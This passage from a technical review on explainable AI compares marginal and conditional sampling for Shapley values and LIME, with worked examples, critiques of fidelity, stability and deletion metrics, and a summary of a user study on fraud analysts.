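Most of the debate concerns Shapley values, where marginal sampling corresponds to noise and conditional sampling to a learned sampler. Olsen and Christensen call conditional Shapley values standard, but the most widely used software computes marginal ones, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026).

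### A copied feature

Suppose a model returns its first feature, $f = x_1$, and the second feature is an exact copy of the first. Both features have a mean of 0, and the input is $(2, 2)$.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction, only $x_1$ known | 2 | 2 |
| Prediction, only $x_2$ known | 0 | 2 |
| Prediction, both known | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 2 | 1 |
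| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |

The two sampling methods give different predictions only when $x_2$ alone is known. Marginal sampling then draws $x_1$ from the whole dataset, where it averages 0. Conditional sampling draws $x_1$ from rows in which $x_2$ is 2, where $x_1$ is also 2. Conditional sampling therefore gives half the credit to $x_2$, which the model does not use.

This is a problem for the premise that an explanation should describe the model's behaviour on inputs it will receive. The conditional samples are all realistic, and in realistic inputs the feature the model uses has the same value as its copy, so the samples cannot show which of the two the model uses.

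Conditional values also depend on which columns the analyst includes. With eight more copies of $x_1$ in the table, each of the ten columns would get 0.2, although the model would be the same. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020). Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the explanation, conditional sampling gave it credit and reduced the credit of the other features.

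### The causal argument for marginal sampling

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the model as a system whose inputs cause its output. They separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the program. An analyst can change one of those numbers without changing anything about the person, so the other numbers keep their usual distribution. In the notation of causal inference, $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the features in $S$ to fixed values instead of observing that they have those values. The average prediction is then

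$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

which is the marginal value function. Observing that $x_2$ is 2 reveals that $x_1$ is 2 as well, but setting $x_2$ to 2 leaves $x_1$ unchanged.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling and used marginal sampling as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should be defined with marginal sampling, and that attempts to estimate the conditional version more accurately are misguided.

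Their experiments add little to this argument. They explained linear models and defined the correct credit for feature $j$ as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. Marginal sampling came closer to this than conditional sampling on simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. But for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison was circular. Frye and colleagues' error measure has the opposite bias because it treats the conditional value as correct.

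The causal argument also depends on separating the program's inputs from the real features they represent. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes into account the causal links between the real features. In its analysis of linear models, the result matches the marginal values if two features share a common cause, and the conditional values if each feature influences the other. In the copied-feature example, changing the copy, $x_2$, has no effect on the original, $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets 2 and $x_2$ gets 0. If $x_1$ were the copy and $x_2$ the original, changing $x_2$ would change $x_1$ too, and each would get 1. The data and the model are the same in both cases, so someone who wants to know about the world needs causal knowledge that neither marginal nor conditional sampling supplies.

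### Two models with the same predictions

The copied feature is also an argument for conditional sampling. Suppose $x_1$ records an applicant's sex and $x_2$ is another column that always matches it. If the bank replaces the model $f = x_1$ with $f = x_2$, its decisions stay the same. But the marginal value for sex falls from 2 to 0, while the conditional value stays at 1.

Frye and colleagues show that this is possible whenever the other features determine a sensitive one. A programmer can solve for the sensitive feature and substitute the result into the model, which removes the feature from the formula without changing any prediction on real data. Frye and colleagues say that conditional values measure how much the model depends on the information in a feature, rather than the feature's place in the formula.

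This answers the objection for anyone who cares about decisions, but not for someone who wants to know what the program computes. Another drawback is that if a model uses only income, and income is correlated with sex, a conditional explanation attributes part of the decision to sex whether or not the bank has a good reason to use income.

### How much the choice matters in practice

The premise that noise rarely produces realistic inputs is weakest when features are nearly independent, because the two kinds of Shapley value are then nearly equal.

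*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) measured the difference by replacing marginal sampling with values from similar rows. It compared the feature rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.80 to 0.82 on insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 on California house prices. The largest changes were for strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude. The results come from only 20 predictions per dataset, and similar rows only approximate conditional sampling. Still, the results suggest that a user can check how much the choice matters before training a generator.

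### Behaviour away from the data

Frye and colleagues consider a model's uncontrolled behaviour away from the data the clearest reason to avoid marginal sampling. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this concern. It defines an explanation as informative if knowing it reduces the complexity of the set of possible models. In one example, all the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the model can take any value in each cell of a grid, provided its average prediction is zero. Marginal Shapley values are uninformative here. If two models make the same prediction for the explained input, changing one model's values in cells away from the line can make their Shapley values match too, without affecting its predictions on real data.

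One could object that trained models have far less freedom than this away from the data. A linear model can't take arbitrary values there, and a penalty on large coefficients restricts it further. Günther and colleagues themselves prove that Shapley values become informative for decision trees of limited depth. A simple model's behaviour away from the data may therefore be quite predictable.

But a model's owner can manipulate that behaviour. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a census income model that favoured one sex, then retrained it to reverse that effect only on unrealistic inputs. Its predictions stayed the same for over 99% of test records. Marginal sampling gave sex much less importance in the retrained model and could make its contribution negative.

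Conditional sampling was less vulnerable, but the importance it gave to sex still fell by more than half. It averages only over rows that match the known features, so if few rows match, those few determine the whole value. This can make it sensitive to changes in rare regions. That sensitivity is sometimes appropriate, since a model that treats a small group of real applicants differently should get a different explanation for them.

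### Errors from the sampler

A learned sampler may fail to produce inputs like those the model will receive. Sarpong and Commey describe it as an additional model that needs validation, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that conditional methods inherit errors in the estimated distribution.

These errors can be hard to see in the explanation. Suppose a sampler has only partly learned that $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, and returns values of $x_1$ that average 1.6 when $x_2$ is 2. The Shapley values become 1.2 and 0.8, which would be the correct conditional values for two normally distributed features with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. A reader who sees only the explanation can't tell whether the features are imperfectly related or the sampler is poor.

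Yeh and colleagues point out that Frye and colleagues' VAE can generate samples whose kept features differ from their original values. Restoring those values afterwards can create a new contradiction. If the decoder returns incomes of 3.3 and 3.3 for an applicant with 3.2 on her form, the corrected sample is $(3.2, 3.3)$. The two incomes no longer match, and the bank's model $11x_1 - 10x_2$ gives the sample a score of 2.2 instead of 3.2.

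Direct networks, which predict the average output from the kept features, avoid sampling but can memorise their training data. Yeh and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest possible training error returns the average prediction over training rows that match the kept features. If every value in the table is unique, a single kept feature identifies the row, so the network returns the model's prediction for that row whenever at least one feature is kept. Every feature then gets equal credit, however the model uses it. If a prediction is 0.5 above average, for instance, each of four features gets 0.125. Regularisation, which discourages memorising, keeps real networks from reaching this extreme.

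An analyst can catch some of these faults by testing generated rows against known constraints, confirming that the kept features haven't changed, and comparing the results of two differently trained samplers. A low error on held-out data is weaker evidence. In the census experiment, Yeh and colleagues also tampered with the direct network, and its validation error barely changed, from 0.0278 to 0.0277. An outside auditor should therefore train its own sampler or network instead of accepting one from the model's owner.

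### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional sampling is right in general. Marginal Shapley values are "true to the model" because they credit only features the model uses, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they spread credit over features that carry the same information. *MCIR* (2026) similarly argues that the two methods estimate different quantities and that their disagreement doesn't show a general failure of Shapley values.

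Chen and colleagues tested each kind of Shapley value on a task they thought would suit it. For the first task, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking.

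That result was almost guaranteed, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its average changes them by exactly its marginal Shapley value, with the sign reversed. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without changing the others. Someone who gets a raise changes the income on both her form and her payslips. To advise her, the bank would need to know which changes she can make and what else they would affect.

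The second task used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional values also credited genes that Lasso had dropped.

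However, changing the model worked about as well as changing the sampling. Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated features, achieved similar results with marginal values. It took seconds to fit, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

### Restricting Shapley values to the manifold

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which is meant to keep the causal reading of marginal sampling but averages only the completed inputs that fall within a region $Z$. This region can contain every input whose probability density exceeds a threshold, or it can be the smallest region that holds a given share of the data, such as 99.9%. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, their values $v_Z(S)$ for any group of features $S$ also differ by at most $\delta$, however much the models differ outside $Z$.

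The copied feature shows what this protection costs. Suppose both features have a standard normal distribution, and $Z$ contains all inputs in which they differ by less than $\tau$. When only $x_2 = 2$ is known, the method averages the values of $x_1$ between $2-\tau$ and $2+\tau$. For the input $(2, 2)$, the Shapley values are:

| Largest difference allowed, $\tau$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
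| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 0.14 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 0.00 |

When $Z$ is narrow, the method gives the conditional answer. To come close to the marginal answer, $Z$ has to include inputs in which the two supposedly identical features differ by several standard deviations, and the method was meant to exclude those inputs. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses causal accuracy when the manifold is thin.

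The compromise works better when features are correlated but not identical. With the same model, $f = x_1$, and a correlation of 0.85, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature, $x_2$, first for 4% of inputs, compared with more than 30% for conditional sampling. When the model was then changed only outside the region holding 99.9% of the data, marginal sampling ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the inputs, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

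They also built classifiers for data on criminal defendants and on crime in US communities. These relied only on race for realistic inputs and on two invented columns for all others. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an invented column first, while marginal and conditional sampling both ranked the invented columns first more often than race. The test favoured ManifoldShap in two ways. The researchers made the invented columns correlate with race, which misleads conditional sampling. They also used the same region $Z$ to build the deceptive models and to explain them, whereas an auditor would have to guess which region a dishonest owner had used.

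### Weighting predictions by density

Yeh and colleagues don't draw a boundary. Their method, Joint Baseline Shapley, fills in the missing features from a fixed baseline $x'$ and multiplies the prediction by the density $p$ of the completed input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}).$$

They prove that this is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms about both the model and the data. One axiom requires that a large change to the model have little effect where the density is low.

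For the copied feature, suppose the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the density is $p_0$ at $(2, 2)$ and zero wherever the features disagree. If only one feature is known, the input is $(2, 0)$ or $(0, 2)$, so $v$ is zero. If both are known, $v$ is $2p_0$. Each feature gets $p_0$, so the copy again receives half the credit. The Shapley values also no longer sum to the difference between two predictions, because $v$ is the prediction multiplied by the density.

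That product can hide the model completely. Taufiq and colleagues give the example $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$ with two independent standard normal features, for which

$$f(x)\,p(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-x_2^2/2}.$$

The model depends only on $x_1$, but the product depends only on $x_2$. A version of the method that averages over random baselines therefore gives $x_1$ no credit.

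In the census experiment, density weighting worked as Yeh and colleagues intended, and the importance of sex fell only slightly after the tampering. On photographs, they deleted the pixels each method ranked highest and measured how far two quantities dropped, using the area under a curve (lower is better). Density weighting did best for the product of prediction and density, scoring 0.207 against 0.27 for plain baseline filling. For the prediction alone, plain filling did better, at 0.504 against 0.549. Density weighting therefore suits someone who wants to know what makes an input both typical and highly scored, but users rarely want that from an explanation.

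### Matching the sampler to the purpose

For debugging a model on tabular data, marginal sampling or independent noise is usually better. A developer needs to know which columns the model uses and how, including mistakes that don't show up on real data, such as the bank's weight of −10 on payslip income. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal values as the default for tree models on tabular data, with a discussion of conditional values when columns are related by design. Marginal explanations may also be easier to follow, since analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave the highest clarity rating to the version that draws every missing feature independently. Learned fills are easier to justify for images, because a classifier can mistake a black patch for a feature.

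Robustness checks need samples that imitate the expected failure. If the payslip system might break and return zeros, the bank should test the model on applicants with a normal income on the form and zero on the payslips. A sampler trained on ordinary applicants would almost never generate such cases. If the concern is a recession, both incomes should fall together, possibly to levels that were rare in the training data. Independent noise is suitable for simulating unrelated errors in separate columns, and a learned sampler is suitable for simulating ordinary variation among applicants.

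A bias audit has to check both whether the model uses a sensitive column, such as sex, and whether its predictions follow the information in that column. Marginal sampling tests for direct use, but a model's owner can evade it by switching to a proxy. Conditional sampling can reveal a proxy, but it also attributes importance to sex when the model uses a legitimate feature correlated with it. An audit should therefore report both results, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* recommends whenever features are strongly correlated. Outsiders who have only a record of past predictions can't report both, because marginal sampling requires new queries to the model.

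Conditional sampling is better for learning about the world if the model is accurate. Frye and colleagues show that if a classifier's probabilities match the true ones, the conditional value of a group of features is the true probability of the outcome given those features. They checked this on a drug-use survey with ten features by training a separate random forest to predict LSD use from each of the 1,024 possible groups of features. The gain in accuracy from adding each feature agreed with its conditional Shapley value in a forest trained on all ten.

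These values still show what predicts an outcome, which may differ from what causes it. They also can't reliably rank features that carry the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that such rankings remain unstable under conditional Shapley values when the features have equal effects. In the copied-feature example, each feature's exact value is 1, so any difference between their estimated values is an error, and that error determines which one ranks first.

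## How to test whether one sampler explains better than another

Most papers that introduce a sampler compare it with LIME on fidelity, stability or deletion tests. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) uses the first two. For fidelity, it computes the $R^2$ of each LIME surrogate on the perturbed samples around the input and averages the results over all test cases. It takes a high $R^2$ as a sign that the coefficients describe the model well near the input, and a stability close to 1 as a sign that LIME has found a linear approximation that works. Neither conclusion follows, and a bank that relied on these scores could pick the worse of two samplers.

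### Fidelity on a method's own samples

Suppose a model squares its only feature, $f(z) = z^2$, and the input is 1. A sampler adds Gaussian noise with spread $s$, so $z = 1 + se$, where $e$ is a standard normal draw. The model's output is then

$$f(z) = 1 + 2se + s^2e^2.$$

A linear surrogate can reproduce the middle term, which has variance $4s^2$. It can't reproduce the last term, which has variance $2s^4$ and is uncorrelated with $e$. The share of the variance that the surrogate explains is therefore

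$$R^2 = \frac{4s^2}{4s^2 + 2s^4} = \frac{2}{2 + s^2}.$$

The surrogate's $R^2$ is 0.67 at $s = 1$ and 0.995 at $s = 0.1$, but the model and the explanation are the same. The surrogate's coefficient is 2 in both cases, because the slope of $z^2$ averages 2 over any distribution symmetric around 1. Comparing these samplers by $R^2$ would show a large gain in fidelity, even though a user would see the same coefficient.

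At an input of 0, the same model gives an $R^2$ of zero for every $s$. The average slope there is zero, so the best line is flat and explains none of the variance, even in a neighbourhood so small that the model's output barely changes. The average $R^2$ over many test cases therefore depends on how many lie on flat parts of the model.

A realistic sampler can get a high score for another reason. Suppose the bank's model adds a term for applicants whose two income records disagree:

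$$f = x_1 + (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

With independent noise of spread $s$ around an applicant whose records agree, the linear fit has an $R^2$ of $1/(1 + 8s^2)$, or 0.11 at $s = 1$. A sampler that always keeps the two incomes equal gets an $R^2$ of 1, because its samples never include a disagreement. The bank may not care about disagreements that never occur, but whether to leave them out is a decision about what to explain, and $R^2$ can't be used to make it. The higher $R^2$ that papers reported for ALIME and VAE-LIME could have come from either effect.

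### Stability and constant answers

A method that returned "debt" for every applicant would be perfectly stable, and related scores also reward constant explanations. Sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation when the input moves a short distance, and Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity. A constant explanation would also get a perfect 1 for regularity, which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define as the average similarity between an input's explanation and those of its neighbours.

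LIME can unintentionally come close to giving the same uninformative explanation on every run. In *s-LIME* (2022), Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest trained on wine data. With a kernel width of 0.1 instead of the default 0.75, every coefficient was zero. If every run gave zero coefficients, the runs would agree perfectly. $R^2$ is a useful check in this case because a surrogate that only predicts a constant can't score above zero.

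Partial shrinkage is harder to spot because smaller coefficients also vary less between runs. Dividing their standard deviation by their typical size corrects for this.

Fidelity and stability can also conflict. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) ran LIME on a function of one feature with different kernel widths. As the kernel widened, $R^2$ fell and stability rose. Their method asks the user for a target $R^2$, such as 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. This is more honest than reporting whichever score looks better, but $R^2$ is still measured on LIME's own samples.

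Gaudel and colleagues found the opposite at very small widths, where $R^2$ was also poor. The ridge penalty probably explains the difference, because it outweighs the data at small widths. Visani and colleagues argue for dropping the penalty, because ridge regression is meant for noisy measurements and a model's predictions contain no measurement noise.

A wider neighbourhood also does not always make explanations more stable. If a sampler draws $n$ points directly from the noise around an input of 1, the coefficient for $f(z) = z^2$ varies between runs with a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt{10/n}$. With 1,000 samples, that is 0.1 at $s = 1$ and 0.01 at $s = 0.1$. The narrow sampler is better on both fidelity and stability here, although the runs again approach the same coefficient with either sampler.

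I would not conclude from this that stability is useless.

An explanation with a low score should not pass, because the score shows that sampling error determines the explanation. A high score shows only that the sampling error is small.

### Deletion tests and the fill they use

A deletion test has to put something in place of the features it removes, and that fill is another perturbation distribution.

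In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking changed with the values used to fill in removed features. They prove that this happens even for linear models. Integrated gradients and occlusion (which blanks out one part of the input at a time) are among the optimal methods when the test sets features to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when it adds uniform noise.

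The way a test changes features can affect which explanation it favours. For the model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 5)$, setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 5, so this test favours explanations that rank $x_2$ first. Adding the same amount of noise to either feature changes the output three times as much for $x_1$, so a noise test favours explanations that rank $x_1$ first. For the same reason, each of POMELO's explanations did best in the deletion test that used the same fill.

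Insertion tests, which start from an image made entirely of fill, give steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score comes from images far from real data. They suspect that methods score well on insertion mostly by quickly bringing the image close to real data.

A more realistic fill doesn't solve the problem, because the fills that removed the most information also produced the least realistic images. Inpainting had the same trade-off. Picard and colleagues propose filling with an image optimised for the particular classifier so that the network's last hidden layer detects no features. This fill improves the trade-off, and it also has the advantage of not being used by any of the usual samplers.

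Yeh and colleagues give the most general version of the argument. They score an explanation $\phi$ by its infidelity,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $I$ is a random change to the input. The score is low if the explanation correctly predicts how much the output changes. They then work out which explanation minimises it. If $I$ is a tiny change to one feature, the winner is the gradient. If $I$ sets one feature at a time to zero, the winner is equivalent to occlusion, and if it removes groups of features with SHAP's weights, the winner is equivalent to the Shapley value. Whoever chooses $I$ has therefore largely chosen the winner. A fair test needs a reason for that choice that comes from the use of the explanation, and it needs to fix the choice before anyone sees the results.

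### Models with known answers

One way around these problems is to explain a model whose workings are already known. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides small neural networks with weights set by hand, each isolating one kind of behaviour. In one, the weight on a numerical feature depends on a category, as when salary matters more to a credit score for one age group than another. In another, one feature cancels the effect of a second. The weights are set by hand because a trained model may not learn the rule that generated its training data, and its explanations would then be checked against a rule it doesn't follow.

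Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw the same distinction, but they take the correct answer from the behaviour of the model under test. They generate data in which it is possible to remove a part, such as the wings from a drawing of a bird, without leaving an artefact. The importance of part $S_j$ is

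$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

the change in the output when only that part is missing. They applied this to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested.

Even this answer depends on how importance is defined. In the earlier loan example, the prediction was 0.70 with income and debt known, 0.40 with only debt known and 0.35 with only income known. Removing one feature at a time gives income an importance of 0.30 and debt 0.35, while their Shapley values are 0.225 and 0.275. If the test uses the removal values as the correct answer, a program that computes Shapley values exactly will get both numbers wrong, though it will rank the features correctly.

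The choice of target matters more when features are correlated. In the copied-feature example, independent noise would score better on a benchmark based on this formula, while a learned sampler would score better on one based on conditional values. Known answers are most useful for comparing samplers with the same target, such as two used to estimate conditional Shapley values.

### Real neighbours as a common test set

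A bank that wants to compare surrogates on its own model could set aside real applicants who resemble the refused one. It would run the model on them and check how well each surrogate predicts the model's outputs. This would test every surrogate on the same cases, none of which came from the samplers.

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) proposed a precursor to this test that measures how well the surrogate agrees with the model within a fixed radius of the input. On a dataset shaped like two interlocking crescents, LIME's surrogate agreed less well with the model at a small radius because distant samples had influenced the fit.

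The table shows the results of a common test on the model $f(z) = z^2$ at an input of 1. The neighbours are normally distributed around the input, and the scores are $R^2$.

| Spread of the sampler | On its own samples | On neighbours with spread 0.5 | On neighbours with spread 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

The narrowest sampler looks best when each sampler is tested on its own samples. If they are all tested on the same neighbours instead, the sampler whose spread matches that of the neighbours does best, so the bank has to decide in advance how different another applicant can be and still count as similar.

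All three surrogates have a coefficient of 2, so the differences in the last two columns come entirely from their intercepts, which users rarely see. Infidelity compares changes in the output and does not depend on the intercept, so it would be the same for all three if the test used the same input changes for each. This makes it the better score when users read only the coefficients.

In the bank's two-income model, real neighbours can't distinguish the coefficients $(11, -10)$ from $(0.5, 0.5)$, because both fit every real applicant perfectly. With many features, an unusual applicant may also have no close neighbours, and such applicants are often the ones whose predictions most need explaining.

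### Telling samples from data

To check realism directly, one can train a classifier to tell generated samples from real data and test it on new examples of both. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier is right only half the time, it has found no difference. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) notes that the result is easy to interpret because it relates to the percentage of samples the classifier can tell apart. The classifier can also show which features distinguish the generated samples from real data, so a bank might learn that its sampler gets job tenure wrong.

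A test for local explanations should compare the samples with real neighbours of the applicant, because samples around one applicant will look different from the whole dataset even if each is plausible. A sampler can pass by copying its training data, so the test also needs to check for duplicates. A sampler can also pass with samples that vary too little to explain anything.

### Noise, an autoencoder and trees on three datasets

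Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) compared samplers in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, using test models for which the correct explanation was known. The models relied on a sensitive feature, such as race or gender, for realistic inputs but behaved differently on artificial ones. A good explanation should rank the sensitive feature first. The data covered 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,000 German loan applicants and 1,994 US communities.

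They compared each method's usual sampling with three generators:

- The VAE encodes a record once and decodes it many times, with random parts of the decoder switched off, so that each copy comes out slightly different.
- The radial-basis generator describes the data as a set of overlapping bell curves and draws from those.
- The tree-based generator follows a path down a random decision tree and sets features to fit the branches it takes. At the end of the path, it draws the remaining features from the values found there in the training data.

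The table gives the share of records for which the sensitive feature came first, averaged over 20 tests each for LIME and SHAP and 15 for IME. (IME estimates Shapley values by swapping in values from training records.)

| Method | Usual sampling | VAE | Radial-basis | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| IME | 0.73 | 0.33 | Not tested | 0.59 |

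LIME was less reliable with the VAE than with plain noise. More than half of the total for noise came from one version of the test models, on which LIME found the sensitive feature at least 98% of the time. Without that version, noise still has the higher average, at 0.22 compared with 0.13 for the VAE. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that they chose poor settings for the VAE.

The tree-based generator did best overall, but its average for LIME combines scores of at least 0.92 in all 12 tests on defendants and loan applicants with zeros in all eight tests on communities. Many features of the communities are percentages that must add up to 100, such as the shares of different ethnic groups, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think the generators failed to learn this. For IME, the usual sampling did better than the tree-based generator. IME already fills gaps with values from real records, so a generator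 had less to improve.

A classifier test from the same paper helps explain the VAE's result. A random forest trained to separate real defendants from noise recognised 98% of the real ones. The figure was also 98% against the VAE's samples, but 79% against the radial-basis generator's and 54% against the trees'. So this VAE's samples were about as easy to tell from real data as noise was. The figures don't include how many generated records the forest recognised.

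The comparison is flawed for LIME because the VAE generated samples near the record, while the other two generators drew from the whole dataset and relied on LIME's weights to favor nearby samples. The scores therefore depend on both how realistic the samples are and how close they are to the record. This VAE also works differently from the one in VAE-LIME, which adds noise to the latent code. Although the results are good evidence that an autoencoder can be worse than noise, they only weakly support the claim that autoencoders usually are.

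A cleaner experiment would change only the sampler. If more than the sampler changes, Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution would at least let readers see what else changed.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also found that using trees reduced the number of samples IME needed by 28% to 51%. The error increased, but they measured it against the result from IME's usual sampling, so part of it may come from the two sampling methods estimating different quantities.

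### Whether explanations help people decide

None of these tests involve the people who use explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, compared eight variants of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing features. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and, except in control cases, a chart of the four most important features. They then judged whether the case was risky and rated their confidence.

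No variant reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times those in the control, and no difference was statistically significant. Moderate effects are still possible, though. For conditional sampling, the odds ratio was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44. If analysts are right 80% of the time without an explanation, that interval corresponds to an accuracy of 73% to 85% with one.

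Confidence rose with all eight variants. Conditional sampling multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58, a variant based on counterfactuals by 1.55, and filling with averages by 1.49. Uniform random values multiplied the odds by 1.02, which is indistinguishable from no effect. An explanation that makes analysts more confident but no more accurate can do harm, because they may stop questioning a model that is wrong.

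The standard scores did not predict which explanations people would find useful. Filling with zeros had the best deletion score but the lowest clarity rating. The variant that had the best insertion score and concentrated credit on the fewest features was among the ones participants found confusing. Across individual cases, none of the standard scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence.

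The study provides little evidence about autoencoders because its conditional variant filled gaps from existing records, with more weight on those close to the case, instead of using a generative model. The researchers left out generative samplers because they considered them too slow for fraud detection, where explanations have to appear within milliseconds. To reach that speed, they trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values. The network for the conditional variant agreed with a full calculation on the most important feature only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for marginal sampling, so the conditional explanations shown to participants included some approximation error.
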